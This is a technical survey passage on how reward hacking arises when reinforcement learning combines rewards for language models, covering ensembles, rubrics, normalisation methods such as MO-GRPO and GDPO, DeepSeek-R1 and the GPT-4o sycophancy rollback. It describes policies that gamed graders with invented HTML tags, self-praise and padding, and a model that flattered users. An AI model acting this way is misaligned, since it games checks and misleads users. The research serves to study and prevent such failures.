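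Labellers chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary model scores the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN's quality head does so in about 73%. The quality head therefore still has a considerable preference for the longer answer within pairs, even though its scores have almost no correlation with length across all answers. Some of that preference may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better.

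The trained policies improved more clearly. GPT-4 compared their answers with the original Vicuna's. Because GPT-4 also favours long answers, Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length, running many training configurations and plotting the best win score at each length. Policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model at 210 tokens or more, under both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm. (Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens.) The competing runs had a larger tuning budget and could also clip high rewards or subtract a penalty proportional to length. The length penalty helped, but less than ODIN. A heavier KL penalty kept answers short but lowered the win score. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's, although they had been told to value brevity.

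ODIN's length loss needs a measurement of the unwanted feature for every training answer. This is easy for length, because anyone can count tokens, but the method can only remove biases that developers have already noticed and can measure.

### Rebuilding a reward from simple features

Kim and Seo asked how few hand-built scores it takes to raise a strong reward model's score throughout training. They used PPO to train two language models for up to 5,000 steps, one on prompts from Anthropic-HH and the other on prompts from AlpacaFarm. Every 500 steps, they scored each model's answers to 805 test prompts with both the hand-built reward and StarlingRM-34B, which served as the gold reward.

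Their length score is the number of words divided by 100. They multiply it by the repetition score and a relevance score, so an answer with almost no relevance scores almost nothing, however long it is. The relevance score measures how close the question and the answer are in the vector space of a text-retrieval model. For closed questions, such as how many films a series has, the full version drops the length and question-relevance scores and rewards similarity to a reference answer and a lack of repetition. GPT-4 sorted the questions into open and closed.

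The table gives the rank correlation between the hand-built and gold scores over the course of training, where 1 means that they always rose together:

| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full version, with closed questions separate | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it. The policy had started repeating itself, so a repetition score was added to discourage this. A relevance score then addressed answers that were long and varied but off-topic. Rewarding relevance alone also failed. Each added score measured something the existing ones missed, so together they reduced over-optimisation.

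Splitting the questions by type also protected other abilities. On a separate test of instruction following, the AlpacaFarm model scored 34.9 both before PPO and after training on the full hand-built reward, but 22.6 when every question used the three-part product. Training directly on the gold model lowered the score to 17.3 but gave the highest win rate on chat prompts (44.0%, against 37.2% for the full hand-built reward).

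Kim and Seo had access to the gold score, so they could see what each version got wrong before designing the next. A developer without a gold score can't do this. They tested only general helpfulness and caution that safety or reasoning might need different features. The gold score stopped rising after about 5,000 steps with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and about 2,000 steps with the 13-billion-parameter one.

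### Several models of the same quality

A developer can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores. These scores form a vector, but they all estimate the same quality. If two helpfulness models give an answer different scores, at least one score is wrong, so it makes sense to be cautious. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model may both be right even when their scores are very different, which leaves the developer to decide how to trade one quality against the other.

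Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_5$: the mean, the minimum, and the mean less a penalty for disagreement,

$$\mathrm{mean}(r_i) - \lambda\,\mathrm{var}(r_i).$$

If four models score an answer at 2 and a fifth overrates it at 7, the mean is 3 and the variance is 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalised score is 1. An answer that all five models score at 2 has a penalised score of 2, so it ranks higher, whereas the plain mean would rank it lower.

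The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single models when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean led to no over-optimisation, but using the plain mean did when labels were noisy. Under PPO, these two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

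Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results when they also varied the pretraining and used human labels for two of their three tasks. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task at each size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet on both the Reddit summarisation and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

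Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On the Reddit task, with the largest reward models, the best-of-n answers beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with varied pretraining, 87.3% with varied fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single model. These win rates are based on scores from a still larger reward model, used as the judge. For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies with lighter and heavier KL penalties. Among the policies that drifted furthest from the starting model, the judge's scores sometimes fell even as the training reward rose. This was clearest with single reward models and rarest with varied-pretraining ensembles.

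Reward models that share pretraining share errors because their fine-tuning starts from the same features. The preference comparisons determine how those features should rank answers like the ones in the data. They provide little information about unusual answers, and models with the same features tend to extrapolate to those in the same way. When a reward model was used to select answers in best-of-n sampling, other models with the same pretraining scored the selected answers higher than separately pretrained models did. Using larger models didn't eliminate this difference.

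Ensemble members pretrained with different seeds still share the same architecture, text corpus and preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults common to every member. In the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Because all the models scored these outputs highly, a penalty for disagreement could not discourage them, but a separate score for length or format would at least have recorded the change.

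This also helps explain why the two experiments reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and models with different seeds can fit random errors differently. A labeller's preference for long summaries, however, appears consistently in the data, so every model learns it.

Later work mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that put several output heads on one shared model or train small add-on modules (LoRA), and a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. It also covers mixture-of-experts reward models, which route each answer to specialised parts of a network. Sharing a model saves compute but gives up the varied pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

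### Whether more criteria reduce exploitation

By 2026 researchers were studying the question with rubrics, which can divide quality into dozens of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies regraded the answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met and measured how many, by weight, all three judges rejected.

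With the weak verifier, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made much the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted answers on the right topic without checking the specific point. Splitting compound criteria might prevent the first kind of mistake, but it would not prevent the others.

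The more serious problem is with the rubrics themselves. Three judges preferred the strong-verifier policy to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

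Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Most of the damage probably lay in qualities that no criterion measured, rather than in how the scores were combined. If a bad combination rule had let the larger set of valid scores crowd out the smaller, answers should have met far fewer of the smaller set's criteria, but the share they met fell only from 51.6% to 49.6%. Despite their many criteria, the rubrics protected conciseness little better than a single score would. The evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

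Adding criteria also can't correct a bias that affects the verifier's marks on all of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such biases by adding 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tracked the score without the bonus separately. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following prompts, this took 116 steps when the bonus rewarded particular words and 478 when it rewarded self-praise. The feature exploited sooner had accompanied good answers more often early in training. On HealthBench, a medical test, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

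Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed criteria instead of adding them, ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric at each training step. They used the same subset for every answer to a prompt so that GRPO could still compare the answers. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, a stronger judge's scores on unfamiliar science questions averaged 50.4% late in training with the full rubric and 57.4% with half of it dropped. The gain on medical questions was smaller, from 28.2% to 30.1%. Dropout hardly changed the peak score but made the later decline smaller. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

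Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a whole, which raised the stronger judge's scores further.

More criteria can therefore reduce exploitation when they measure something new, as relevance did for Kim and Seo. Rubrics that mostly list things to include seem to shift exploitation into padding and errors. Yang and colleagues mention RIFL, a method that appends criteria penalising known failures, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training. Mahmoud and colleagues leave a controlled test of added negative criteria to future work. They also explain that such criteria are scarce because it is much harder to list all the ways an answer can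 mislead than to list the facts it should contain.

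## Adding rewards together: weights, scale and variance

In a weighted sum, a reward's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary among answers to the same prompt. If one reward's scores vary far more than the others', a developer can set equal weights and still train the model almost entirely on the quality that reward measures.

### Effective weights

Suppose a developer scores a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness and adds the two scores with equal weights. Among answers to the same prompt, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. GRPO bases each answer's advantage on how far its total is from the group's average, so a score affects training only to the extent that it correlates with the total.

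Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two scores, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for their standard deviations, and $T = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$ for the total. If the scores are independent, the covariance of $r_1$ with $T$ is $w_1\sigma_1^2$, because $r_2$ adds nothing to it. Dividing by the standard deviations of $r_1$ and $T$ gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_1, T) = \frac{w_1\sigma_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2}},$$

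and the formula for $r_2$ has $w_2\sigma_2$ on top. With both weights at 1, the denominator is $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. The correlation with the total is therefore 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness. If the scores are normally distributed, an answer with above-average helpfulness has a 97% chance of a positive advantage. An answer with above-average harmlessness has a 53% chance, which is barely better than a coin toss.

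A reward's effective weight is thus $w_i\sigma_i$, its nominal weight times its spread. In this example, harmlessness would need a nominal weight of 10 to match helpfulness. The mismatch can arise simply because one quality is scored from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 1. It can also arise because the model is already safe on most prompts, so its answers get very similar harmlessness scores.

The spread of a reward changes during training too. If a fraction $p$ of answers pass a pass/fail test, the standard deviation of that reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half the answers pass and about 0.1 when 99% do. A formatting reward therefore has a large influence while the model is learning the format and a small one afterwards, even if its weight stays fixed. This is one reason some methods adjust the weights during training or learn them from a constraint.

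### Giving every reward the same spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation for any number of rewards, including ones that are not independent. For GRPO with an unweighted sum and very large groups, they show that

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total and $X_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards conflict, $X_i$ is negative and can outweigh $\sigma_i^2$. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.3 in the earlier example. The correlation between harmlessness and the advantage is then −0.21, so training pushes harmlessness down even though its weight is positive. Both scores may be perfectly accurate, in which case the fault is entirely in the way they were added.

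MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}.$$

Every reward now enters the sum with a standard deviation of 1. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. In the conflicting example, both correlations become 0.59. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding a constant to it no longer changes the advantage.

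They first tested this on a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among 50 options and receives three rewards, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found good options sooner than GRPO, which was slow to raise the two less noisy rewards or failed to raise them at all. The experiment shows that noise in one reward can make it harder for GRPO to improve the others. It doesn't test how MO-GRPO handles conflicting rewards, because all three rewards rank the options in the same order on average.

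Translation provided a conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained models with about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The readability scores had the larger spread. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training, considering both accuracy and readability:

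| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

For both models, GRPO raised readability but lowered translation quality, while MO-GRPO raised both scores. Sampling more answers per prompt made GRPO's imbalance worse. With Sarashina, going from two answers to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64. The results for a third model, Qwen, are harder to interpret. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time, so that preference must have depended on something the two rewards did not capture.

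Llama's result under GRPO also involved a flawed readability score. In one example the model shortened the English sentence instead of translating it, and scored 0.99. The same thing happened when Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese with a different readability score. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When they gave any output in the wrong language a very bad readability score, the share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

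Most of MO-GRPO's advantage in that experiment therefore came from limiting the influence of a faulty reward, and repairing the reward had much the same effect. Normalisation helped because the faulty reward, the readability score, happened to vary more than BLEURT. If BLEURT had varied more, normalising would have increased the readability score's influence.

A third experiment, on general instructions, used two rewards: the score from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and a score for how closely an answer matched the length of a reference. GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two equally important rewards conflict. However, a model that had learned nothing would score about the same,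 and they did not report an independent measure of quality for this task.

Fixing the scale in advance, using means and standard deviations estimated from older translation data, avoided the imbalance nearly as well as normalising within each group. This suggests that the important step is putting the rewards on a sensible common scale. However, fixed scales need an extra pass over the data and may be wrong for new kinds of text.

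### GDPO and the size of the gap

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) later reached nearly the same formula in *GDPO* while working on a different problem. They point out that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can erase the difference between a small improvement and a large one.

Their example has two answers, each scored by two pass/fail rewards. If the worse answer fails both tests and the better one passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and each total is 0.5 away from it. Dividing these distances by the sample standard deviation, 0.71, gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2. The distances from the mean double to 1, but the standard deviation also doubles, to 1.41. The advantages therefore stay the same, although the answers now differ on twice as many tests.

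GDPO normalises each reward separately. When the totals are 0 and 1, the answers differ on one reward, which contributes −0.71 and 0.71, and tie on the other, which contributes nothing. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute, and the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. For answer $j$ to a prompt,

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A_{\mathrm{sum}}^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{sum}}^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{batch}}(A_{\mathrm{sum}})}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathrm{batch}}(A_{\mathrm{sum}}) + \epsilon}.$$

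With equal weights, the first two steps are the same as in MO-GRPO. The third step normalises again, over all the prompts in the training batch, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. This keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. It divides the whole batch by one number, so it preserves the difference between the two example groups. Some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge without this step.

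GDPO reduces but does not eliminate aliasing, in which different reward vectors get the same advantage. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer totals 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO gives each answer nonzero advantages on the two rewards, but they are equal and opposite, so they cancel unless the rewards have different weights.

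In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. They averaged the results over five runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%. The smaller model scored 0% on formatting when trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, even though that version also separates the two example groups.

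They then used GRPO and GDPO to train models to solve maths problems in no more than 4,000 tokens, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. On AIME, a hard competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family solved 29.8% of problems before training, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. GRPO cut the overlong share to 10.8% but also lowered accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO cut the overlong share to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. The two methods were closer on easier tests, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate with larger models. Results were similar in programming, with a third reward added for code that runs without errors. On the CodeContests problems, programs from both methods passed 65.6% of test cases, but 2.5% of GDPO's programs failed to run, against 3.9% of GRPO's.

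Ye and colleagues found a larger effect with their image captions, whose three scores vary continuously. They trained one model with GDPO-style separate normalisation and another with the rewards summed first, using equal weights for both. On DCScore, which tests accuracy and completeness, the model's score rose from 43.3 before training to 52.0 with separate normalisation, but fell to 38.0 with summed rewards. On CapArena, which compares captions head to head, it rose from −34.0 to −12.0 with separate normalisation and fell to −71.8 with summed rewards.

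*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a smaller comparison between normalising each reward separately and summing the raw rewards, with everything else held fixed, including the overall size of the advantages. Accuracy stayed near its peak with separate normalisation. With the raw sum, the reward with the larger spread dominated, and accuracy peaked early and then drifted down.

### When one reward is easier to earn

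Two rewards with equal spreads can still differ in how easy they are to raise. In the maths experiment, a model can satisfy the length limit just by stopping sooner, but getting more answers right requires better reasoning. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it started falling again after about 400 steps.

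Liu and colleagues tried reducing the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the limit's effect. If the model can earn the length reward easily, even a small reward is enough to make it do so.

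Changing the rule worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length point only to correct answers. A short wrong answer, which previously earned as much as a long correct one, now earns nothing. A long correct answer earns 1 and a short correct answer earns 2, so length can only break ties between correct answers. The results on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Length point | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
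|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination was more accurate than the original model. The conditional reward also made the effect of the weights predictable, with lower length weights steadily producing more overlong answers.

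Another defence changes the update instead of the rewards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty that grows with the squared size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes when the model's parameters change. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model have little effect on its reward.

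Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the usual sum of a formatting reward and a correctness reward. Without regularisation, the 0.5-billion-parameter model focused too much on formatting and reached 52.1% accuracy. It reached 56.2% with gradient regularisation, though its formatting was slightly worse, and only 44.2% with a KL penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% without regularisation, 75.7% with gradient regularisation and 72.4% with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues call the excessive focus on formatting a kind of reward hacking, even though neither reward can be hacked on its own. This report treats it as a fault in how the rewards were combined rather than in either reward.

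A single reward can show the same pattern if some prompts are easier than others. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the unregularised model's accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

Gradient regularisation also helped when the reward was a poor measure of correctness. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a small language model that could see the right answer and graded responses from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Unregularised policies had learned to get higher grades by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Accuracy ended at 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

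Their theory fits this last result better than the formatting one. They argue that a very sharp peak in a proxy reward is probably an error, because the true reward should change smoothly between similar answers. The GSM8K experiment measures both formatting and correctness exactly, so the theory doesn't explain why the balance between them improved. The proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete words, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a peak that is flat but wrong.

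### What normalisation cannot fix

Normalisation equalises the influence of the rewards, whether or not the differences in their scores are meaningful. Suppose four answers have harmlessness scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if the scores had been 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the differences are only noise in the reward model, that noise affects the update as much as a strong preference would. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error this causes in GRPO's estimate of the update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes it a hundred times larger if everything else stays the same. Normalising each reward separately creates this risk for every component.

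Pass/fail rewards have a related problem once nearly every answer passes. For example, in a large group of answers, half might be correct and 95% well formatted. After normalisation, being correct adds 1 and being wrong subtracts 1, while good formatting adds 0.23 and bad formatting subtracts 4.36. A correct answer with bad formatting therefore gets −3.36, and a wrong answer with good formatting gets −0.77. In a plain sum with equal weights, the two would have tied. Normalisation has given formatting the same influence as correctness, even though the model has almost mastered formatting.

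A similar problem may explain why four attempts to use GDPO variants failed in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs. None beat a baseline that combined the rewards into one score and used a gate. The first attempt normalised five rewards separately, and *What Broke & Why* attributes its failure to dilution of the correctness signal. It recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness, as in Liu and colleagues' length experiment. These are summaries of individual runs, one of which ran out of memory, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

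Normalisation also amplifies a bad measure if its raw spread is small. When Ye and colleagues replaced the reference captions behind their coverage score with older, weaker ones, DCScore fell from 52.0 to 46.8, whereas dropping the coverage reward gave 51.8. Using the weak references was slightly better than dropping the reward on CapArena (−17.3 against −19.3), but worse on the other two tests.

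When there are three or more rewards, some can outweigh another even if all of them are accurate. Suppose rewards for detail and completeness have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with a reward for brevity. Ichihara and colleagues' formula for normalised rewards then gives brevity a correlation of −0.16 with the advantage, so training lowers it. Adding a near-duplicate reward has the same effect as raising the original reward's weight. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for these correlations when setting the overall size of the update. When combined with GDPO, however, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, which leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged.

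Developers can weight the normalised rewards to express priorities. Ichihara and colleagues suggest this when objectives, such as safety and style, differ in importance, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. They leave the choice of weights to future work, and a reward's variance does not indicate its importance or reliability.

### DeepSeek-R1: limiting an unreliable reward

Developers of large models have also controlled a reward's influence through the choice of prompts and the length of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, gives the reward for the final stage of reinforcement learning as

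$$R = R_{\mathrm{reasoning}} + R_{\mathrm{general}} + R_{\mathrm{language}}.$$

The reasoning reward is the equally weighted sum of two rule-based scores, one for accuracy (such as whether a maths answer matches the reference or code passes its tests) and one for format. The general reward adds a reward model's score to a format score. The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language.

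DeepSeek scored reasoning prompts with rules and general prompts with reward models, although the formula appears to add all the rewards together. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, each with its own reward model, so helpfulness and safety scores were never added for the same answer. A difference in their scales therefore could not make one outweigh the other within a group. However, answers to helpfulness prompts get no safety score, so the reward penalises a harmful answer to one of these prompts only if the helpfulness model happens to score it low.

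The language reward applied to both kinds of prompt, and DeepSeek tested it separately on a smaller model. The model increasingly mixed languages as training went on without the reward. Adding it kept the language consistent and left maths performance about the same, but coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find output in a consistent language easier to read.

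DeepSeek was more cautious with its reward models. The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that longer training on the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In a run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek had already tried to remove length bias from this model by matching the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in its training data.

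The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rule-based rewards wherever possible because they are harder to exploit. For R1, DeepSeek later used no learned reward on reasoning tasks. Running the preference rewards for only 400 steps limits the damage from a flawed reward, much as early stopping does, but doesn't improve the reward itself. The R1 report does not compare different lengths, so it doesn't show whether 400 steps was the best choice.

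### GPT-4o: adding a signal to the mix

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

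OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 29 April 2025). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models with many reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

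A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. When a primary reward is the only signal, its correlation with the total reward is 1. Adding an independent reward with the same effective weight lowers that correlation to 0.71, and adding one with twice the effective weight lowers it to 0.45. OpenAI did not publish its weights or its formula, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

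The episode probably involved both a bad measure and a bad rule for combining rewards. OpenAI said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, which made the new signal a flawed measure of what is good for users. It was still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the combined reward gave the ratings enough influence to overcome the signal that had been holding sycophancy back. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Without the separate reward curves, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

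None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user data. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in them. Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

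## Giving more weight to the worst-served objective

Normalisation gives each reward a comparable influence, but the rewards are still added together, so an answer can fail completely on one objective and make up for it with high scores on the others. Several methods combine the rewards differently so that the lowest score counts for more.

### Mean, minimum and soft minimum

Suppose a developer scores answers from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, clarity and safety. One answer scores (0.9, 0.9, 0) and another scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Both average 0.6, so an equally weighted sum gives them the same reward, even though the first has the lowest possible safety score.

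Using the lowest score as the reward separates them but ignores every other score. (0.9, 0.9, 0) gets the same reward as (0, 0, 0), so making an unsafe answer more helpful doesn't raise its reward until it becomes safer.

The soft minimum is a compromise between the two rules:

$$\mathrm{softmin}_k(r_1,\dots,r_M) = -\frac{1}{k}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k r_j}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of objectives and $k$ sets the sharpness. As $k$ approaches 0 the result approaches the mean, and as $k$ grows it approaches the minimum. With $k = 5$, the terms for the first answer are 0.011, 0.011 and 1. Their average is 0.341, its logarithm is −1.08, and dividing by −5 gives 0.22.

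| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Soft minimum, $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each objective's share of the influence is its term divided by the sum of all the terms. In the first answer, safety has 98% of the influence and the other two objectives have about 1% each, so a small gain in safety is worth about 90 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. In the second answer, each objective has a third of the influence.

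When the scores are close together, the soft minimum is roughly the mean minus a penalty for variance:

$$\mathrm{softmin}_k(r) \approx \mathrm{mean}(r) - \frac{k}{2}\,\mathrm{var}(r).$$

The first answer's scores have a variance of 0.18, so the approximation gives $0.6 - 2.5 \times 0.18 = 0.15$, against a true value of 0.22. With $k = 1$ the approximation gives 0.51 and the true value is 0.50. With $k = 10$ the approximation gives −0.30, which is below the lowest score, while the true value is 0.11.

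The difference matters if a developer uses the variance penalty itself as the rule. An answer scoring (0.9, 0.9, 0) is better than one scoring (0.5, 0.5, 0) on two objectives and equal on the third. Yet with $k = 5$ the penalised mean is 0.15 for the better answer and 0.19 for the worse one, because the better answer's scores are further apart. The soft minimum rises whenever any score rises, so it ranks the two correctly, with 0.22 for the better answer and 0.19 for the worse one.

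### RVPO: a soft minimum inside GRPO

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) applies the soft minimum to reinforcement learning. Its method, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group of sampled answers, as GDPO does, but then takes the soft minimum of the normalised scores instead of adding them.

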